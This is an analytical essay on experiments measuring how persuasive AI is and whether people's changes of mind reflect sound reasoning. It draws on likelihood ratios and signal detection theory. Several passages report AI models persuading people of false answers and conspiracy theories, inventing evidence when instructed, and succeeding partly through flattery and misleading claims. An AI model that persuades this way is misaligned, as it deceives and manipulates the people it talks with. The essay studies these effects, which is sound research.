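Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The later experiments with expert persuaders fit this pattern. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

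The tie with the coached debaters doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. Coaching had increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five after coaching. They changed opinions as much as the slowed AI, which made more than twice as many claims. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else in what they wrote was persuasive.

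Models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and tested the model's ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Training some open models to be more persuasive raised their persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by about as much.

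The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, its training and its instructions. These changed opinions by 15.9 points on average. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

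The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, or they may themselves add to the persuasion. The researchers lean toward the first explanation, partly because telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. This is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence comes from all the conditions together, where they found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. This suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones, though they may persuade just as well.

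### More evidence, or more than anyone can check?

If AI persuades better than expert humans because it presents more information, a listener who changes her mind might be responding to the additional evidence, or she might be yielding to more material than she can check.

One reason to think the AI persuades through evidence is that thirty good reasons usually should move a person further than three. If the assistant had told the woman about ten independent trials of her supplement instead of one, it would have been odd if she were no more convinced. In the experiments, people's opinions also responded to the kind of thing that ought to change them. Facts persuaded them more than stories and moral appeals did, and participants said they learned more and heard stronger arguments when the AI could write at length.

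The drop in accuracy damages this view less than it seems to. In the most persuasive conversations, about 70% of 22 claims, or 15 to 16, were accurate, compared with fewer than five in the average conversation. A listener who somehow spotted and rejected every false claim would still have heard about three times as many true ones as in the average conversation, and might reasonably have changed her mind further.

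The first argument against counting these changes of mind as responsiveness to reasons is that no listener has time to give the claims more than a cursory check. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new claim arrives about every 23 seconds, and the listener also has to read the rest of the message and write a reply in that time. She can ask whether a claim sounds plausible and fits what she already knows, but a confident falsehood about an unfamiliar subject will often pass that test.

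The claims are also poor evidence because the model selects them all to support one side. A capable model could probably have produced just as many for the other side. Someone who knew this should be less impressed by the number of claims, unless she also heard an opponent who was trying equally hard. And if she takes the number as a sign of a strong case, she will be as impressed by 37 bad claims as by 37 good ones.

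Some of the findings fit both views. The AI's advantage over humans was 5.4 points among listeners who knew a fair amount about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The advantage may have been smaller among well-informed listeners because they had already heard the evidence, or because they were better at spotting weak claims. The ratings of argument strength also fit both views, since a person overwhelmed by information could sincerely report that the arguments were strong.

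The finding that volume matters suggests that people respond to content that looks like evidence, and not just to a friendly or flattering tone. They are responding to it *as* evidence only if the same number of worse claims would have persuaded them less. Neither set of experiments tested this by holding the number of claims fixed and varying how well they supported the conclusion. Slowing the AI down changed the length, speed and detail of its messages all at once, and telling a model to provide information changed both the number and the accuracy of its claims.

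### How far "superhuman" goes

Kobi Hackenburg, who led these studies, gave a talk in March 2026 called *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion? The Science of Superhuman Persuasion*. The results justify the word "superhuman" when AI is compared with skilled humans who have the same amount of time. When the AI is held to the same speed and message length as the humans, it is only as persuasive as they are. The first comparison matters more to anyone worried about what AI will do in practice, because nobody outside a laboratory is likely to make it wait 92 seconds before replying. The second is better evidence of whether AI's arguments are better than human ones.

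No study has shown that an AI system can convince almost anyone of anything, though the word "superhuman" can also suggest this. A chess program much stronger than the world champion will beat practically everybody, but persuasion depends on a listener who can simply decline to be convinced. A system can therefore be more persuasive than the best human and still be far from irresistible.

Judging by the measured effects, current models appear to be far from it. A change of 13 points would take someone from 40 to 53 on a 100-point scale. Even under the most persuasive conditions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people who initially disagreed moved by an average of 26.5 points. The best strategy in the petition experiments raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, so on balance it made no difference for roughly three-quarters of people. In the donation experiment,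 the share of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

In the policy experiments, the debaters picked positions they expected to argue well, on questions where informed people already disagree, so the experiments did not test whether AI can persuade people of just any claim. Other experiments show that models can also move people toward believing conspiracy theories, but those too measured average changes among people who had started out unsure.

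The setting also favoured persuasion, because participants were paid for their time and gave a stranger's arguments more sustained attention than most people give to politics. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, suggests in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuasive ability may be harder to turn into influence outside such experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. The woman's sister, or a doctor she has seen for twenty years, might still persuade her better than the assistant.

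If an AI system could convince anyone of anything, we would learn nothing about a person when it changed her mind, because it would have changed anyone else's too. Present systems fall well short of that, so we can still learn something about people from who changes their mind and in response to what.

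## What a single change of mind can prove

How much we can learn from a change of mind depends on how probable it was under each explanation. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under a rival. Suppose people who weigh evidence would drop the supplement after a conversation like the woman's 60% of the time, and people who can't resist an argument would drop it 90% of the time. Then her dropping it favours, by 3 to 2, the hypothesis that she can't resist an argument. If both kinds of people would drop it equally often, her decision is no evidence either way.

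Philosophers call the principle behind this the law of likelihood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains, the strength of evidence depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, not on their size. An observation with probabilities of 8% and 2% under the two hypotheses is as strong as one with 80% and 20%, though it will turn up a tenth as often. To get the odds that the woman weighs evidence, we would have to multiply the ratio by the odds we gave before the conversation. An observer who initially thought she was four times as likely to be a pushover as to weigh evidence would need 4 to 1 evidence to reach even odds.

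The classical school of statistics associated with R. A. Fisher, and with Neyman and Pearson, rejects the law of likelihood. Likelihoodists accept it but would use it only when each hypothesis fixes exact probabilities. "She is responsive to reasons" doesn't do that, since it covers people who catch nearly every bad argument and people who catch slightly more than half. The example below therefore uses invented numbers, which show how the inference works but aren't estimates about real people.

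### Three invented listeners

We will call the woman who weighs reasons discriminating, the one who yields to any skilled arguer suggestible, and the one who never or almost never yields obstinate. The table gives the probability that each listener changes her mind after one argument, which is either sound (it gives good reason for its conclusion) or specious (it only seems to).

| Listener | Ordinary persuader, sound argument | Ordinary persuader, specious argument | Much stronger persuader, sound argument | Much stronger persuader, specious argument |
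|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Suggestible | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Obstinate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose the woman changes her mind after a sound argument from the ordinary persuader. This favours discriminating over obstinate by 0.8 to 0.1, or 8 to 1, so it is good evidence that she isn't obstinate. But the ratio between discriminating and suggestible is 0.8 to 0.8, or 1 to 1, so it doesn't favour either. That ratio would still be 1 to 1 if she heard ten sound arguments and accepted them all.

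Now suppose the assistant also tells her that the supplement can't work because its label looks cheap, and she shrugs this off. A discriminating listener would yield to the sound argument and hold out against the specious one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For a suggestible listener the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so this pair of responses favours discriminating over suggestible by 4 to 1. All of that comes from the specious argument, while the sound one counts against obstinacy. (Multiplying the probabilities assumes that her first response doesn't affect her second, which may be false if the first conversation tired or annoyed her.)

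The example also assumes that the argument caused the change, but someone who is unsure may switch anyway. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. They assumed that a student would switch answers by chance with this probability:

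(1 − confidence) / 2

In the first experiment, students were on average only 21% confident about the last question they discussed, so about 40% would be expected to switch answers by chance. After talking with the model, 79% switched. One student's switch is therefore only about 2 to 1 evidence that the conversation had an effect. In a later experiment, students were right and on average 95% confident, which implies a chance rate of 2.5% by the same formula, yet 42% switched after the model argued for the wrong answer. A single switch in that experiment is about 17 to 1 evidence that the conversation changed the student's mind, but it is no evidence that the student was responding to good reasons.

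### When the persuader is much stronger

If the stronger persuader gives the woman a sound argument, the chance that she accepts it is 0.95 if she is discriminating and 0.6 if she is obstinate, so her acceptance favours discriminating by only about 1.6 to 1. A change of mind with the ordinary persuader at least showed that she was open to argument, but with the stronger one it hardly shows this, because most people change their minds.

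The pair of responses that distinguished a discriminating listener from a suggestible one keeps most of its strength as evidence. Its probability is now 0.95 × 0.15, or about 0.14, for a discriminating listener and 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for a suggestible one, so the ratio is still 3 to 1. But the discriminating listener now gives this pair in 14% of trials instead of 64%. She usually accepts both arguments, which favours the hypothesis that she is suggestible by only 1.1 to 1.

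If the listener really is discriminating, a tester would therefore need an average of about four specious arguments from the ordinary persuader before the evidence favoured discriminating over suggestible by 20 to 1. With the stronger persuader, the tester would need more than forty.

The pair also no longer rules out obstinacy. An obstinate listener now accepts the sound argument and rejects the specious one by luck in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of trials, which is more often than the discriminating listener does.

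Some of this depends on the assumption that the stronger persuader moves obstinate people too. If they ignored what it wrote, their probability of changing their minds would stay at 0.1, and a change of mind after a sound argument would be 9.5 times as likely from a discriminating person as from an obstinate one. But it still wouldn't distinguish discriminating people from suggestible ones, because both accept sound arguments equally often.

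### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, which began in the psychology of the senses, describes the same problem in a form researchers can apply to data. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses it to separate people's ability to distinguish real and fake news from their general tendency to call news real or fake. In the standard model, summarized in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average evidence on trials with and without a signal, in units of the evidence's spread. The criterion (c) is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

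For persuasion, we can call it a hit when someone accepts a sound argument and a false alarm when they accept a specious one. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

With the ordinary persuader, the discriminating listener has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and a c of 0. The suggestible and obstinate listeners both have a d′ of 0, so neither can tell sound arguments from specious ones. They differ only in their readiness to accept arguments, with a c of −0.84 for the suggestible listener and 1.28 for the obstinate one. When the woman accepts one sound argument, she scores a hit, but people can score many hits either by discriminating well or by accepting nearly everything. We can't calculate her d′ or c without also knowing her false-alarm rate.

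With the stronger persuader, the discriminating listener's d′ falls to 0.61 and her c to −1.34. If the persuader had made her readier to accept arguments without changing her d′ of 1.68, she would have accepted 95% of sound arguments and about 48% of specious ones. She would still have shown the telling pair in about half of trials. Her poorer discrimination accounts for the rest of the fall, from about half to 14%.

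A low d′ needn't be a fault in her, because d′ also depends on how hard the arguments are to tell apart, just as people do worse on an eye test when the letters are smaller. A persuader who is good at making specious arguments look sound lowers her d′ without changing anything about her. So even if we measured a low d′ in her conversations with a superhuman persuader, she might still see through a salesman's bad arguments.

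In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) calculated discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) for each of 274 Americans who had judged 80 political headlines true or false. On average, participants accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones. The reliability of the scores, roughly the share of the differences between people that isn't noise, was 0.91 for threshold but 0.68 for discrimination. So 80 judgements measured how readily a person accepts headlines much more reliably than how well that person tells true ones from false ones.

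The standard formula relating a test's length to its reliability implies that the discrimination score would need about 340 headlines to reach a reliability of 0.9, and that ten headlines would give only about 0.2. These figures don't carry over directly to a ten-minute conversation, which gives a listener more to judge than a headline does. But they make it unlikely that one response could measure anyone's discrimination.

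### Holding out

Suppose the woman keeps her supplement instead. If the ordinary persuader's argument was sound, her refusal favours obstinate over each of discriminating and suggestible by 4.5 to 1 (0.9 to 0.2), but doesn't help tell those two apart. If the argument was specious, her refusal favours discriminating over suggestible by 4 to 1 but hardly separates discriminating from obstinate, because the probabilities of refusal are 0.8 and 0.9.

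A discriminating listener has a 0.15 probability of rejecting a specious argument from the stronger persuader, while an obstinate one has a 0.4 probability. Because the obstinate listener is almost three times as likely to reject the argument, doing so is evidence of obstinacy, even though it is the right response. On these numbers, someone who resists a superhuman persuader is more likely to be obstinate than discriminating, unless discriminating people were much more common to begin with.

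Training people to resist misinformation raises the same difficulty. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites recent findings that such "inoculation" may make people more inclined to call any statement false. A researcher who counted only the falsehoods people rejected would mistake this tendency for better judgement. To check for it, the study included true and false statements on both sides of the climate debate. One inoculation, aimed at accuracy, helped people spot false statements that favoured delaying climate action but did not help with the other types of statement.

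### From groups to individuals

Researchers sometimes have a model argue for a claim with one group and against it with another. Suppose belief rises by 10 points on average in the first group and falls by 10 in the second. These averages don't show that the typical participant could have been moved in either direction, because each participant heard only one side. Everyone might have moved 10 points in whichever direction the model argued. But the averages would be the same if half the participants would only ever have moved up, by 20 points, and the other half only down, by 20.

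Random assignment makes the two averages comparable, but it can't show how the two responses go together in one person.

We can learn very little about individuals from group averages when effects are modest, but a great deal when almost everyone changes their mind. In the study by Ballot and colleagues, 12% of participants crossed the midpoint from belief to doubt. If 12% would also have crossed the other way, had they started as doubters and heard the opposite case, the share who could be persuaded in both directions might be anything from 0% to 12%. But if 95% changed their minds in each group, that share would have to be at least 90%, because no more than 5% would resist each case.

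The same caution applies to comparisons between true and false claims. Jones and colleagues found that, in students' first conversations with a model that disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. Perhaps every student was somewhat discriminating, but the same figures could come from a class in which half of the students accept 84% of both kinds of argument, and the other half accept 84% of arguments for right answers and only 30% of arguments for wrong ones. Half of that class would not discriminate at all, even though the class average is what we would expect from moderately careful students.

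### Observations that would separate the hypotheses better

The most direct test is to give each person several sound arguments and several with flaws they can spot, as in the invented example. The two kinds should match in length, tone and number of claims.

A cruder test compares an argument with a bare assertion. Jones and colleagues showed some students only a line stating which answer was correct. This persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Something in the conversations clearly mattered, but it could have been the reasons or only how fluently the model gave them.

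A tester could also have the assistant argue both sides. A person may reasonably move both ways, since each side may have good arguments, but moving just as far toward the side with much weaker evidence is a bad sign. The test needs good and bad arguments on each side because people have a lower threshold for accepting claims that suit them, as Hubeny and colleagues found with political headlines. If every bad argument in the test favoured the other party, someone who rejects bad arguments only when they favour that party would seem able to tell good arguments from bad.

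There is also a practical problem, because the first conversation has already changed the person who enters the second. Someone who has just heard strong evidence *should* be harder to move back. It may be better to use several similar claims, such as ones about invented supplements, and argue for some and against others.

We could also ask the woman to restate the argument that convinced her and say where it is weakest. If the point about bad weeks changed her mind, she can probably explain it, whereas someone who gave in to a confident tone may remember only the conclusion. Asking for the weakness is the better test because she can't just repeat what the assistant told her. But people sometimes forget good reasons and keep the beliefs they based on them, and an articulate person can explain an argument that didn't influence her.

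People can also notice a fault without reacting to it. When Jones and colleagues gave students no feedback on their answers, students rated an adviser that had been wrong on the first four questions as wrong more often than one that had been right on all four (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet on the last question, the first adviser persuaded 89% of students and the second persuaded 90%.

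Applying an argument to a new case is harder to fake. Suppose a friend started using a cream when his back pain was at its worst, and he tells the woman that it cured him. If she has understood the point about bad weeks, she may wonder whether his back would have got better anyway. If she has only learned that her supplement is useless, she has nothing to apply to his case. The test should also include a case where the argument fails, such as a trial that randomly gave half of its patients a dummy cream when their pain was at its worst. Natural recovery would help both groups equally, so it couldn't explain a difference between them. Someone who dismisses this trial too has learned to repeat the argument without understanding it. Failing the test is less informative than passing it, because even capable people often fail to carry an idea from one subject to another.

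Her other beliefs may also provide evidence. If she now distrusts the trials because the manufacturer paid for them, she should become a little more doubtful of other trials funded the same way, but her belief that she sleeps badly should not change. If a single rating falls by 20 points while related beliefs stay the same, the fall looks more like a concession to the assistant. However, a persuader can supply a set of beliefs that fit together, as conspiracy theorists often do, so the most useful evidence comes from connections between beliefs that the assistant never mentioned.

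If a person still holds a new belief after a delay, that is evidence that she wasn't merely complying, but it is much weaker evidence about whether she is discriminating or suggestible. A suggestible person may keep a new belief for years if nobody argues with her again, while a careful person may drop it the next week after reading a better study. Asking people why they kept or gave up the belief would make the delayed test more informative.

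If three of these tests each favoured discriminating over suggestible by 3 to 1, together they would favour it by 27 to 1 if they were independent, but they probably aren't. A well-educated, talkative person may be good at both restating an argument and applying it elsewhere, even if neither ability had anything to do with her change of mind. Varying the quality of the arguments avoids much of this problem because it tests the change of mind itself.

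### Following belief message by message

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried to learn more from each conversation. On their experimental platform, PersuasionTrace, participants rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message from the persuader, so researchers can see when a belief moved as well as how far. The persuader was GPT-5, which wrote short messages arguing against whichever side the participant leaned toward.

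In one group, 84 people discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid". The researchers sorted their ratings into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster moved by an average of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 moved by an average of 0.44, shifting a lot early on and then drifting partway back. The overall average, about 0.23, describes neither cluster well. But the researchers had set the method to find two clusters, so it would have found two even if people varied smoothly. They also acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall.

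The timing of the change also fits both readings. Someone who shifts early and then drifts back may have taken a good argument seriously and later thought of an objection, or she may have given in to the first confident message and recovered a little once the novelty wore off.

Moore and colleagues labelled messages by style, so the labels don't show how good each message was. Their reasoning category covers any use of facts or logic, so it would include a fabricated statistic, and they had told GPT-5 that it was allowed to lie. They mostly chose subjective claims, partly because they worried that on factual ones people might just respond to how credible the persuader seemed. As a result, nobody can say which participants ended up closer to the truth.

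They did run versions of two of the tests described above, but only on simulated listeners, which are programs that stand in for people. One of these, a language model, moved from 0.01 to 0.93 on whether felons should regain the right to vote when GPT-5 argued in favour. When it started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against, it didn't move. The researchers also replaced GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or false. Two simulated listeners based on language models moved further in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. A third, built around a network of linked beliefs, moved less.

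The 84 people also rated several related beliefs before and after the conversation. Moore and colleagues used these ratings to check how well the simulated listeners matched real ones, but such ratings could also show whether a person's change of mind spread to the beliefs it should have affected. When the researchers predicted one participant's ratings from those of another with similar starting beliefs, the average error was about 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, which gives an idea of how much similar people differ.

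Moore and colleagues point out that asking for a rating after every message may make people stick to an answer they have just given. They also leave the question of how long the changes last to future work. A natural next step would be to have the persuader alternate between sound and specious messages, so that each participant's ratings included responses to both. With four messages per conversation, each person would see two specious arguments. That is about half the number needed in the invented example with an ordinary persuader, and a small fraction of the forty or more needed with a much stronger one.

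## Persuasion toward true claims and toward false ones

A listener who can tell good arguments from bad ones should usually be easier to persuade of a truth than of a falsehood, because truths tend to have better evidence. The truth advantage is the amount by which persuasion works better for true claims than for false ones. Someone who yields to any skilled persuader would show no truth advantage, provided the persuader argued equally well for true and false claims.

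Measuring whether people move further toward true claims than false ones is an imperfect substitute for testing them with sound and specious arguments, because persuaders often argue badly for true claims or convincingly for false ones. In one experiment described below, a human adviser defended a correct answer by writing that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A model can also defend a falsehood by citing invented studies that would settle the matter if they were real. So when people move further toward truths, they may be judging the arguments well, or the persuader may have argued weakly for the falsehoods.

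### Conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with 2,724 Americans in total, including the participant whose belief about chemtrails went from 49 to 99. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a computer randomly assigned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to argue for or against it.

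| Study | Model and instructions | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without its safeguards, free to invent evidence | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o, same instructions | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

In Studies 1 and 2, people moved about as far toward a conspiracy theory as away from one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent the shift toward conspiracy theories. Some of the theories may be true, since participants chose them and the researchers simply treated conspiracy theories as stand-ins for claims with little evidence. But many of the theories would have to be true to hide a large advantage for true claims.

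Participants in Study 1 also rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 compared with 3.84 on a five-point scale) and said they had learned more from them. A fact-checking model, however, gave the claims made for the theories lower accuracy scores, averaging 70 out of 100 compared with 79. This seems to count against the idea that people recognise good arguments, but the participants couldn't see those scores, and invented evidence can be more impressive than real evidence. They had also chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model that argued against the theory was contradicting them to some extent, and they rated it as more adversarial.

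Large changes were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the case for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while the case against led a smaller number to abandon it more fully. We might expect this if good evidence is decisive for the people who take it in. But the researchers noticed the pattern only after collecting the data. Also, people who heard the case against started at about 55 on average, which left them slightly more room to fall than to rise.

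Study 3 did produce a truth advantage, but part of it arose because the model did not always argue the side it was assigned. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, it tried to argue for the theory in only 85% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of the others, it began by arguing for the theory but shifted to arguing against it as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the researchers looked only at theories that the model would argue both for and against, the case against was still more persuasive by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1), half the original gap of 6.4.

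This 3.2-point advantage is the best evidence of discrimination in the three studies. The claims on each side were now about equally accurate (90 and 91 out of 100), so the sides presumably differed mainly in how well the facts supported the conclusion, and people moved less toward the conclusion with weaker support. But the advantage is small and only just distinguishable from zero, and a model instructed to be accurate may also have hedged more when it argued for a conspiracy theory. Belief still rose by 8.2 points even in the quarter of Study 3's pro-theory conversations with the most accurate claims.

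### Taking it back

After the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them. A second conversation then rebutted the model's false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points in Study 1, ending 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 14.6 points in Study 2, ending 3.2 points below.

Like the chemtrails ratings, these drops could come from people who weigh reasons or from people who agree with whoever spoke last, especially since the researchers had endorsed the last speaker in advance. Even the drop below the starting point could be reasonable if the rebuttal gave people new facts against the theory, or if they took the use of fake evidence as a sign that there was probably no real evidence for it.

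To tell the two kinds of people apart, researchers would have to give some participants an accurate case against a theory and then a false "correction" of it. People who weigh reasons might resist the false correction, at least if they could spot its errors. But only people who had heard the case *for* a theory got a second conversation, and an ethics board might well object to adding the false correction.

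### A quiz with money at stake

Conspiracy theories are an awkward test because people can reasonably disagree about some of them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) instead used quizzes of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some questions were trivia, and others were forecasts, for which the model based its arguments on the outcome it rated most likely. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers gave the answer the persuaders argued for.

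For each question, a computer randomly decided whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one conversation, Claude had to argue that Darwin's ship was not called the Beagle. Claude wrote that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that people get confused because he wrote about beagles.

Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude pushed 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This looks like an enormous truth advantage, but people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. They would have "agreed" with a truthful persuader most of the time without ever hearing from one. A fairer comparison is with the accuracy of the people who worked alone:

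| Persuader | Change in accuracy when it pushed right answers | Change in accuracy when it pushed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| DeepSeek v3 (a second study, with some different questions) | +8.3 points | −17.5 points |

This comparison isn't quite fair either, though it seems to show that truth has no advantage, or even that falsehood has one. People working alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, so a truthful persuader could raise accuracy by at most 30 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by 70. Relative to those limits, Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers when it argued for the truth and made about 22% of the right answers wrong when it argued for falsehoods.

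Despite this apparent truth advantage, it isn't clear from these data whether people were better at accepting truths than at resisting falsehoods. Many of the errors were probably guesses, which are easier to change than answers people know. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using questions that about half of people answer correctly on their own.

The differences between individuals are easier to interpret. Each quiz taker heard only about five arguments for right answers and five for wrong ones, so luck alone would make scores vary. When Claude argued for right answers, the standard deviation between quiz takers was 16 points, and a rough calculation suggests that luck would produce about 15. When it argued for wrong answers, the standard deviation was 32 points, and luck would produce about 24. So people seem to have differed very little in how often they accepted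 truths and a good deal in how often they accepted falsehoods, as did the discriminating and suggestible listeners in the last section. But some of the variation among real quiz takers must come from how much trivia they knew rather than how well they judged what Claude told them.

Claude also became less persuasive during the quiz. Its success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question. Its success with right answers fell by less than half a point per question, a drop that could be due to chance. DeepSeek's results were similar, but human persuaders were as successful at the end as at the start.

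Most of the pattern could come from quiz takers growing warier of everything Claude told them, rather than learning to tell its good arguments from its bad ones. Nearly everyone accepted the right answers, and when acceptance is that high, the same loss of trust lowers it by fewer percentage points. The odds of accepting an answer fell by about 6% per question for wrong answers and 4% for right ones.

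Liu and colleagues found some direct evidence that quiz takers grew warier. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, Claude's overall success rate with that person was lower (60.5% compared with 72.6%). There was almost no such gap with human persuaders, though we would expect one if these quiz takers were simply more sceptical in general.

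### People who already have an answer

Jones and colleagues largely avoided the ceiling problem in their four experiments. Their students got 49% of the questions right before talking to anyone, and the researchers chose which questions each student would discuss. In the first two experiments, the early conversations were about questions the student had answered very confidently, and the last was about one they were unsure of. The student's confidence made a big difference, as the table shows. The table covers only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the student. Its last two columns give d′ and c, with a switch to the right answer counted as a hit and a switch to the wrong one as a false alarm.

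| Conversation | Switched when the adviser was right | Switched when the adviser was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, confident students, GPT-4.5 (Experiments 1 and 2) | 84% | 57% | 0.82 | −0.59 |
| Last question, unsure students, GPT-4.5 (Experiment 1) | 76% | 82% | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| First four questions, confident students, GPT-4.5, no feedback (Experiment 3) | 81% | 48% | 0.93 | −0.41 |
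| The same, but a one-line hint instead of a conversation (Experiment 3) | 25% | 32% | −0.21 | 0.57 |
| Last question, confident adults, human adviser (Experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Last question, confident adults, GPT-5 (Experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |

These are all group figures, so they don't describe individual listeners.

When students were unsure, GPT-4.5 persuaded them slightly more often of wrong answers than of right ones, though the difference could be due to chance. When they were confident, it persuaded them more often of right answers. To check this, Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments and estimated a truth advantage of about 1 point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

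Confidence mostly helped people keep right answers. If it had simply made them stubborn, it would have helped them keep wrong answers as well. For people who started with the right answer, the predicted chance that a model would talk them out of it fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. For people who started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. So people who were confident and right seem to have known something that helped them resist, while people who were confident and wrong were still persuaded of the truth most of the time. The woman who was sure that her supplement worked would be among the confident and wrong if the assistant was right about it.

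This may also explain why Costello and colleagues found no truth advantage in their first two studies. Their participants all started out unsure, and we would expect unsure people to move equally far in both directions, given the results of Jones and colleagues.

Confident knowledge is also fairly rare. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

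### What the conversation adds

In the part of Experiment 3 shown in the table, bare hints toward wrong answers worked about as well as bare hints toward right ones. This suggests that remembering the right answer doesn't fully explain why students reject arguments for false claims. A student who remembers the right answer can reject a false claim without noticing anything wrong with the argument, but she would also reject a bare hint toward the wrong answer.

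Compared with a hint, a conversation raised the share of students who switched to the right answer by 56 points, from 25% to 81%. It raised the share who switched to the wrong answer by only 16 points, from 32% to 48%. This difference is probably the strongest sign in any of these studies that people respond to the content of arguments, because a confident tone alone should have helped both sides about equally.

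This result should be read with caution because each student in this part of the experiment heard only right advice or only wrong advice in the first four conversations. The truth advantage was just 6 points on the first question (65% against 59%) and then grew, perhaps because students slowly formed an impression of their adviser instead of judging each argument. Such an impression should also have affected the last question. But there, without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students to give up a right answer and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could be chance.

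Conversations arguing for false claims also persuaded students. They led 42% to abandon a right answer on that last question, while hints led only 17% to do so. People who could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones would have given way much less often.

Advisers may also have succeeded through something other than argument. Jones and colleagues had a model label the strategies in every conversation. When they considered the strategies together, only flattery and misleading statements predicted that the adviser would succeed. An adviser that flattered the participant in its opening message had about two and a half times the odds of success, even after the researchers allowed for what the participant had written first. This suggests that the link with flattery doesn't arise only because advisers often flatter people who have just agreed with them. The researchers note that only an experiment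 that randomly assigned flattery could show whether it caused the success.

### How much the persuader contributes

In Experiment 4, human advisers had a truth advantage of 32 points, compared with 15 for GPT-5. Decision-makers did not know in advance whether their adviser was a human or an AI, although 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed afterwards that it was an AI.

Much of the human advantage depended on what the adviser believed. Advisers had answered the questions themselves before the researchers told them which side to take. Some then had to argue against an answer that they and the participant had both started with. These advisers won 74% of the time when the shared answer was wrong, but only 26% of the time when it was right. Advisers who defended their own original answers won 56% of the time when those answers were right and 43% when they were wrong, a difference that could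 be due to chance.

People may be bad at arguing for claims they believe are false. If so, much of the truth advantage reflects the adviser's discomfort rather than the listener's judgement. But when two people both get a question right, the answer may also be easy to see, and then the listener's judgement explains some of the advantage.

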